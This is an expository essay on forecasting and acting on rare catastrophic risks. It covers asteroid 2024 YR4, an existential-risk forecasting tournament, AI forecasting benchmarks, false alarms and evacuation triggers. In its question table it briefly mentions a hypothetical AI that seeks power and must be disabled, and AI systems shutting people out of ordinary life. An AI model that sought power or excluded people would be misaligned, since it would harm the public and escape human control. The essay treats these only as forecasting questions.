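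Ground telescopes could not determine whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 until they could observe it again in 2028, after the deadline for diverting OSIRIS-APEX and around the first launch date for Janus. Webb could see much fainter objects and had two suitable opportunities to observe the asteroid, on 18 and 26 February 2026. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. NASA (2026) stressed that the asteroid had not changed course and that only the prediction had become more precise.

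Before the Webb observations, the standard deviation along the line of the asteroid's possible positions was 23,000 km, and about 2,600 km of that line led to a lunar impact. Webb cut the standard deviation to 720 km. In advance, observations that precise had about a 90% chance of lowering the probability of a lunar impact below 1% and about a 4% chance of raising it above 50%.

The value of Webb's answer depends on what space agencies would have done with an impact probability of 4.3%. If they would have prepared a scout spacecraft anyway, Webb most likely saved them the expense. If they would have waited, the observations were valuable because there was a 4% chance that they would give the agencies two more years to build one. Either way, two observing sessions on an existing telescope cost little compared with a space mission.

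Astronomers had missed a chance to learn even earlier whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth. Radar measures an asteroid's distance precisely, but only while the asteroid is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until 29 December, but its operators did not yet know that the asteroid mattered. Had the larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico not collapsed in 2020, it could have supplied by 2 January the precision that optical telescopes took months to reach, according to estimates that Borzych collected, and the public might never have heard of the asteroid.

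Old images can also provide early evidence with little effort. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) reports that the 2004 alert over Apophis ended after only a few days, when astronomers found the asteroid in images taken three months before its discovery. During the 2024 YR4 alert, astronomers searched archives back to 2016 but found no credible sightings from the asteroid's earlier passes. They rejected doubtful ones because a misidentified dot could have distorted the calculated orbit. *2024 YR4* (2026) has since reported possible detections in survey images from 2016.

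### Why this hazard is unusually tractable

Astronomers know how asteroids move and roughly how large their measurement errors are, so they can calculate the current probability of impact and how the next observation is likely to change it. They can also check their error model against new observations. When Webb found the asteroid again after nine months, it was half a standard deviation from its predicted position. A lake manager watching for rising variance has no comparable model of what the lake will do next.

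Planners also knew the time of the possible impact to within minutes, so they could count backwards to find the last useful launch date for each mission and compare those dates with the known gap in observations.

The agreed thresholds determined who had to be told and when the planners had to meet, so nobody had to argue about whether a 1% chance of impact was worth reporting while the estimate was changing daily. They did not commit anyone to launching a mission, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) treated its own threshold as guidance.

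These advantages depend on seeing the asteroid for long enough. De Wit and colleagues consider a 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit. Ground telescopes would have lost sight of it in early February 2025, with the impact probability still above 1%, and only Webb could have ruled out an impact that spring. New surveys will find many more asteroids of this size, so there may not be enough time on the few telescopes that can follow them.

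## How well have forecasters judged emerging risks?

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI rest largely on people's judgement, because nobody has equations for these events like those for an asteroid's orbit. Researchers can test that judgement by comparing people's probabilities with what happens. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments suit such risks badly, because the answers come slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

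### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and Tetlock's organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a tournament on these risks anyway, from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with proven records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts in fields related to existential risk. Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons. They could win prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

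Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for being right. For long-range questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which Rose Hadshar describes in a summary written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted others' answers best earned more. The institute hoped that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at forecasting. This seems to hold for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds for long-range ones.

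The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, taken from Hadshar's summary and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe is defined here as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
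| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The difference on AI is large enough to reverse a decision. An agency that should act on any risk above 2%, like the one in the earlier examples, would act if it used the experts' estimate of 3%, but not if it used the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

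Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as Bayesians should, but less so if they sought confirmation on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. Some participants later gave more mundane reasons for this lack of change. They had argued in slow comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

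The experts' and superforecasters' medians partly reflect who took part and how the questions were asked. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. Wording also affects estimates of very small probabilities. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute researcher thought the wording would sway tournament participants less, but even a small fraction of that effect would matter.

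The institute kept questions about catastrophic biological risk out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Most participants answered them in a separate survey afterwards. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 and 1% for a natural one. The median chance of extinction was 0.01% for an engineered pathogen and 0.0018% for a natural one. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3.3%, more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Ord's estimate covers more than extinction and runs to 2120, but that probably explains only a small part of the difference. The superforecasters also thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord thought the pathogen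 was far more dangerous.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Four questions concerned how fast AI would improve, and this is the probability that each group had given to what happened:

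| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. So the forecasters weren't uniformly cautious about new technology. Experts expected faster progress than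 superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The two groups both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

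Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always predicts no change gets an excellent score every year until the catastrophe, but gives no warning of it.

Pooling the participants' forecasts by taking the median made them about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Pooling works when individual errors cancel out, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, such as expecting AI to improve slowly. When two groups disagree as sharply as these did, the pooled figure also depends on who was invited. On extinction from AI, 88 superforecasters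 and 29 AI experts answered, so their combined median would be close to the superforecasters' view.

### Does a good record show whom to believe about catastrophe?

The short-range results did not show whose long-range estimates to trust, though the institute had hoped they would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. A decision-maker therefore can't yet use forecasters' track records to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

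This doesn't show that skill is unrelated to long-range views. With 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions also partly reflect luck. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-range views would appear as about 0.15, at the edge of what the study could detect. The 38 questions aren't 38 independent tests, because many depend on the same underlying trends.

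On each of the four AI questions, experts had given the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters had. All four outcomes mostly reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they are counted as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent and the ratios could be multiplied.

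Even 65 to 1 would be evidence about how fast AI improves, not how dangerous it is. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. With this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what AGI would do once it existed, which none of the 38 questions tested.

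Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, weakly support the lower estimates. The median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% among the best-scoring superforecasters and 3% among the best-scoring experts, compared with 12% among all experts. However, only five experts were in that top group. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together, so their higher scores may not mean they are better at predicting events.

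More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answers will extend the test from about three years to eight, which is still a small part of the period to 2100.

### Why rare events resist scoring

Time is not the only difficulty, because the choice between two low probabilities can change whether prevention is justified. Suppose one forecaster gives every event of a certain kind a 1% chance, and another gives every one 0.1%. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 and prevention costs 5, the first forecast justifies prevention and the second doesn't.

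Forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.0001 and one who gave it a 0.1% chance gets 0.000001, a negligible difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

A better scoring rule can't solve this, because each event that doesn't happen provides very little evidence about which forecast is better. That outcome is only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as likely under a forecast of 0.1% as under one of 1%. After 38 events in a row don't happen, the odds have shifted towards the lower forecaster by a factor of just 1.4. Shifting them by a factor of 20 would take about 331 in a row.

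To test the two forecasters fairly, we can collect a number of independent events, count how many happen, and believe the 1% forecaster if the count reaches a cutoff. The binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching the wrong verdict:

| Forecasts | Believe 1% if at least | Chance of error if 1% is right | Chance of error if 0.1% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 event happens | 68% | 4% |
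| 299 | 1 event happens | 5% | 26% |
| 473 | 2 events happen | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | 3 events happen | 5% | 3% |

Keeping both error rates at or below 5% requires 628 forecasts. At one forecast a year about a single hazard, that would take more than six centuries. Asking about many hazards at once is quicker, but only if the hazards are independent. Ten ways for AI to cause a disaster are not ten separate tests if they all become more likely together. Waiting longer would not help with forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

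### Which near-term questions are worth asking?

Even when nobody can score a long-range forecast, researchers can look for earlier events that should change it. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee named events that were reasonably likely to happen sooner and would change their estimate a lot. The researchers turned these into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

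McCaslin and colleagues rank the questions by what they call value of information. Elsewhere in this subject the phrase means the gain from making a better decision. Here it measures how far the answer is expected to move someone's estimate. Let *U* be extinction and *c* the nearer event. Then

VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability *q* is from an old one *p*:

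KL(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

They then divide by the entropy of the original estimate, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the highest value any answer could have. The result is the share of the uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove on average.

One of the best questions asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have shut many people out of ordinary life. It would count, for example, if they froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and said that this event would multiply it by 13.4, which makes 3.35%. Suppose a forecaster with these views gives the event a 1% chance. If it doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to 0.22%, so that the average stays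 at 0.25%. The calculation is then:

- if the event happens: 0.01 × 0.0564 = 0.00056
- if it doesn't: 0.99 × 0.00002 = 0.00002
- total, divided by the entropy of 0.0175: about 3.3%

If the forecaster thought the event was ten times less likely, the share would be about ten times smaller, so dramatic events that almost certainly won't happen make poor forecasting questions.

For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The table gives the five best questions from the interviews and the best one from the platforms.

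| Question | Answer by | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |
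| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligent AI (platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% |

Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones from the platform (p = 0.025). That figure comes from only eight people, all sceptical about AI risk. They disagreed widely about individual questions, and one person's high answer could raise a question's average. The same eight had also helped to choose the most promising of the 75 questions, whereas the researchers had picked the platform questions by popularity, so some of the advantage probably comes from how the questions were selected. I expect a repeat with more people to find a smaller advantage.

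A question can also score high without being useful for a decision. If the loss is 1,000, a rise in its probability to 3.35% would justify spending 20 on prevention but not 40, yet the question scores 3.3% in both cases.

The scores also don't account for timing. The most informative question is whether AI has already caused large-scale deaths while people failed to respond effectively. The answer would be strong evidence, but it might come too late to act on. McCaslin and colleagues found some evidence that superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI with human intentions. If this difference holds up in larger samples, the sceptical superforecasters are waiting for evidence that tends to come last.

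Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought extinction more likely after a warning event such as AI shutting people out of ordinary life. A reader of the institute's summary objected that a warning might also frighten governments into acting, which would lower the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that they may not have expected this event to provoke much of a response. In a related study with many of the same people, the worried participants said that a series of escalating disasters with many deaths would make them less worried about extinction. A warning can therefore raise or lower a forecast of risk, depending on how people are expected to respond.

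### Can AI make better forecasts?

Superforecasters are expensive and slow, and AI systems now forecast about as well as they do on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

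The superforecasters in that comparison had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they had also worked largely alone and with little updating, which is not how they normally forecast. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten those prices.

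Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old baseline by having ten professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the best AI team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Live tests like this are more convincing than tests on past events, where a system may have already seen the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* finds this weakness in several earlier claims of parity.

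These results apply only partly to catastrophic risk. The tree method relies on conditional questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Alexander also reports that experts still thought the systems weaker than top superforecasters. AI systems, like human forecasters, also tend to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year, and it has since done so.

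AI forecasters make some new tests practical. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about the growth of civilisations, because researchers can replay a saved game as often as they like, changing one thing at a time, to see how often an outcome occurs and what causes it. Collecting 628 outcomes is easy in a game, but skill at forecasting rare events there may not carry over to the real world.

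### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to follow the same people over time. In November 2025, its *Introducing LEAP* announced a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, first surveyed that summer. One question asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each pace of progress, and revised the report after a reader objected. These shares are easily mistaken for probabilities, but someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be certain that progress will be moderate and expect some panelists to label it differently.

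The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel answered a question from the first survey again in 2026. With repeated forecasts, researchers can apply the first section's test for overreaction without waiting until 2100. They will need many repetitions, because the rule behind the test holds only on average.

The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probability that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

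| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimated risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario by 2050 and by 2100, and twelve times as high by 2030. Forecasters on both sides said this is because rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Judging by their record, rapid progress is what superforecasters and experts are most likely to underestimate, so a decision-maker might reasonably give the rapid-scenario column more weight than the panel would.

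The panel expects smaller disasters much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event happens, both groups put the chance of it coming by 2031 at one in four, and by 2035 at one in two. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Some forecasters gave lower estimates of catastrophe because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

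## At what point should a warning trigger action?

A forecast gives a probability, and someone still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule for this. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that the villagers stay at home when a wolf finally comes. Let *C* be the cost of protection, *L* the loss that protection would avoid, and *p* the probability of the event. Protecting the flock costs *C* whether or not there is a wolf, and staying at home costs *pL* on average. If there will be no later chance to act, the villagers should therefore respond when

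p > C/L.

Roulston and Smith put the cost of responding to an alarm at $60, for six villagers who each give up an hour's work, and the loss from a wolf attack at $600, for three sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his alarms might then be false.

In the earlier examples, prevention costs the agency 20 and the catastrophe would cost 1,000, so prevention is worth its cost once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 2%. This calculation counts only the loss that prevention would avoid, so if prevention would save just 400 of the 1,000, the threshold would be 5%. Even above the threshold, the agency may do better to wait if it could still act after better evidence arrives, as the earlier rule for late evidence shows.

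### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the agency faces 1,000 situations, and 1% of them will end in catastrophe. Its alarm detects 90% of the catastrophes and also goes off in 10% of the harmless situations. It will go off in 9 of the 10 catastrophic situations and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so an alarm means an 8.3% chance of catastrophe. That is about four times the 2% threshold, so the agency should act on every alarm, even though 92% of them are false.

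| Policy | Spent on prevention | Lost to catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Always act | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Act on every alarm | 2,160 | 1,000 | 3,160 |

The 10% and the 92% both describe false alarms, and people often confuse them. The 10% is the share of harmless situations that set off the alarm, and the 92% is the share of alarms that are false. When the event is rare, the share of alarms that are false can be very high even if few harmless situations set one off.

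The threshold for action is the lowest probability that triggers an alarm, and most alarms will come from higher probabilities. If an agency acts on every probability above 2%, far more than 2% of its alarms will usually turn out to be real.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to volcanoes in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026). They used forecasts that a machine-learning model would have made from past seismic records. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. Acting on the forecasts would have cut total losses by 36%. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, it would have cut them by about 90% despite 40 false alarms, though that figure depends on a single eruption. Over short periods,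 the alarms could cost more than they saved because years can pass without a deadly eruption.

Under the study's assumptions, a missed eruption at Whakaari costs $4 million on average, so the cost-loss rule would set the threshold for action at a probability of about 12.5%. But the threshold that would have saved the most money was a model output of 0.89, so the output is probably not a reliable probability, even though it looks like one. People have to find the best threshold for such a score from its past record of hits and false alarms.

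### What false alarms do to trust

In *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, dropped the assumption made so far that everyone obeys every alarm. She combined models of the signal, of how people respond given what they remember of earlier alerts, and of the consequences. A lower threshold gives people more time but produces more false alerts, which can make them less willing to respond to the next one. Paté-Cornell points out in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004) that missed events also reduce trust.

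If the agency loses enough trust, it should switch to a stricter alarm. Suppose the stricter alarm detects only 60% of coming catastrophes but goes off in just 1% of harmless situations. If people always obey both alarms, the total cost is 3,160 with the sensitive alarm and 4,318 with the strict one. If people always obey the strict alarm, the sensitive one is still better as long as they obey it at least 83% of the time.

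Roulston and Smith calculated the best probability threshold for issuing warnings when people are less likely to respond if the threshold is low. In their simplest case, protection costs almost nothing, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so half comply when it is 50%. The best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule gives a threshold near zero. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather. For rare events and users very intolerant of false alarms, however, raising the threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are very uncommon for rare events.

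The evidence on how people respond to false alarms is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and finds more deaths in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This is the most worrying result because it is based on deaths rather than on what people told researchers. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the statistical model didn't capture.

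*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents said they would take shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, which surveyed 997 people in Kyushu, Japan, found no significant link between the actual share of false alarms and the share people perceived, but those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), however, found that people's impressions of accuracy depend partly on experience and affect how much they trust the forecasters.

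*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants received advice and decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that participants followed the advice less when 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when there were nine fewer false alarms. The effect was moderate, and LeClerc and Joslyn found that a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference. Participants complied more and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

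An agency can therefore protect trust without raising its threshold much. It can publish the probability, so that people don't take a 10% warning to mean the event will happen, and it can explain each false alarm afterwards. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, says that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond as readily to the next warning, though repeated false alarms are harder to explain away. Publishing the probability also lets people choose their own thresholds according to what they stand to lose by acting. A café owner loses little money by closing for a day, while a hospital that moves its patients puts some of them at risk.

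### Hurricanes and the price of an early decision

A city that orders a hurricane evacuation early must rely on a less accurate forecast. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average distance between the US National Hurricane Center's forecast positions for Atlantic storms in 2025 and their actual positions. The last column is a rough calculation of what these errors mean for a city. It assumes that a storm does serious damage if its centre passes within 60 km of the city, that the forecast track runs directly over the city, and that errors follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction.

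| Hours ahead | Average error | Chance of serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 300 km | 20% |
| 96 | 205 km | 29% |
| 72 | 158 km | 37% |
| 48 | 99 km | 55% |
| 24 | 60 km | 79% |

A city that needs 72 hours to evacuate has to decide when even a forecast of a direct hit is more likely than not to be wrong. To evacuate before most of the storms that do hit, it must also evacuate when the forecast track passes some distance away. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) used a model based on past storm tracks to estimate how often such evacuations would be unnecessary. If officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places more than 90%. Deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year across major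 population centres.

Those percentages are probably too high for today's forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in forecasts made one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Better forecasts also make the last hours more useful to a city that can respond quickly. Using forecasts from 2014 to 2018, Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, found that in some regions each six hours cut from a lead time of 48 to 72 hours can reduce the rate of false alarms, and so of needless evacuations, by more than 10%.

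Waiting improves the forecast sooner in some places than in others. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr imagine a major hurricane due in 36 hours, with a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds in a particular city. If the city is Miami, their simple model suggests that the forecast will not improve much for at least 12 hours, so officials might as well order the evacuation now. If it is Norfolk, Virginia, the next 6 to 12 hours should remove much of the uncertainty, because the storm may turn out to sea, so it could be right to wait. A threshold based only on the current probability would treat the two cities alike, since they face the same probability and may have the same costs.

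In worked examples for Norfolk and for Galveston, Texas, *A dynamic decision model applied to hurricane landfall* finds that officials can cut costs by up to 8% if they consider how later forecasts may improve, instead of deciding afresh at each forecast. This saving is worthwhile, but a city could easily lose as much by misjudging how long its evacuation takes.

### Placing a trigger on a growing quantity

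A hurricane forecast includes an arrival time. For many other hazards, people instead watch a quantity, such as the number of infections in an epidemic, as it grows towards a dangerous level. They can use it to set a *trigger*, an observable condition chosen in advance to start a specified response. The trigger has to be low enough for the response to be complete before the quantity reaches the dangerous level.

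Let *D* be the dangerous level, *R* the response time, *M* the longest delay before anyone learns that the quantity has crossed the trigger, and *T* the time the quantity takes to double. During the delay and the response it doubles (R + M)/T times, so the trigger can be no higher than

D / 2^((R + M)/T).

Suppose the response takes 12 months. If the quantity doubles every four months, it will double three times during the response, so the trigger must be at *D*/8. If it doubles every two months, the trigger must be at *D*/64. Now suppose the agency measures the quantity every three months and needs another month to analyse the result, so it may learn four months late that the quantity has crossed the trigger. The agency may also be unsure about *D*, and want to be safe even if the true value is only a quarter of its best estimate.

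| What the trigger allows for | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Response of 12 months | D/8 | D/64 |
| The same, with up to 4 months of delay | D/16 | D/256 |
| The same, with D uncertain by a factor of 4 | D/64 | D/1,024 |

Delay lowers the trigger more when growth is fast. The same four-month delay lowers it by a factor of two if the quantity doubles every four months (first column) and by a factor of four if it doubles every two (second column). Uncertainty about *D* lowers the trigger by a factor of four in both columns, which means starting eight months earlier in the first and four months earlier in the second.

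Misjudging the growth rate can be worse than either. Suppose the agency expects the quantity to double every four months and sets its trigger at *D*/16, but it actually doubles every two months. It will then reach *D* eight months after crossing the trigger. The agency may not learn of the crossing for four months, which leaves only four months for a 12-month response. It should therefore treat faster growth as a reason to act in itself, and recalculate the trigger with every measurement. The same arithmetic applies to AI developers' capability thresholds when a dangerous ability grows steadily enough to measure.

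A trigger can also be too low, because many quantities that begin to grow stop long before they become dangerous. Suppose that after each doubling there is a 60% chance of another. A quantity at *D*/8 then has a 22% chance of reaching *D*, one at *D*/64 has a 4.7% chance, and one at *D*/256 has a 1.7% chance. The agency's bar for the full response is 2%, so it should start that response at *D*/64 but not at *D*/256. If growth and measurement delays require a trigger at *D*/256, no trigger for the full response is both early enough and high enough to be justified. The agency then needs faster measurements, a quicker response or a cheaper step that it can justify starting early.

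The choice of what to measure also affects how well a trigger works. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat, and estimated that tile failures would destroy a shuttle about once in 1,000 flights. Their evidence included poorly bonded tiles found during maintenance. A NASA contractor later redid the analysis, counting only tiles that had come off in flight. One had come off in the first 68 flights, and the estimated risk fell to one in 3,000. After two more came off, the estimate returned to about one in 1,000. Weak bonds were a better basis for a trigger than lost tiles because they were common enough to count and appeared before any tile came off.

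### London's flood defences

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan ties its triggers to sea level, which rises slowly. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, published the plan in 2012 to protect about 1.4 million people in and around London. Nobody knew how far the sea would rise by 2100, so the planners considered increases of up to 2.7 metres. A barrier built for the worst case might have been a huge waste, but one built for the expected case might have been too small.

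The planners therefore estimated the water level at which each defence would stop giving enough protection. They took the date when each projection of sea level reached that point and subtracted the time needed to plan, approve and build a replacement, which gave the latest date for a decision. If the sea rises faster than expected, the decision comes sooner. The Agency monitors sea level and other indicators, such as the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. After a ten-year review, it announced in 2023 that defences upriver of the Thames Barrier would need raising by 2050, 15 years earlier than first planned. It intends to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier, and to have the new or upgraded barrier working by 2070.

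Thirty years from decision to operation is about as long as the existing barrier took. A flood in 1953 prompted the government to consider a barrier, which came into use in 1982.

The trigger is much easier to set when growth is slow and steady. If the sea rises 5 mm a year and the response takes 30 years, the trigger should be 15 cm below the dangerous level. If the sea rises twice as fast, the trigger should be 30 cm below that level. In the earlier example, doubling the growth rate moved the trigger from an eighth of the dangerous level to a sixty-fourth.

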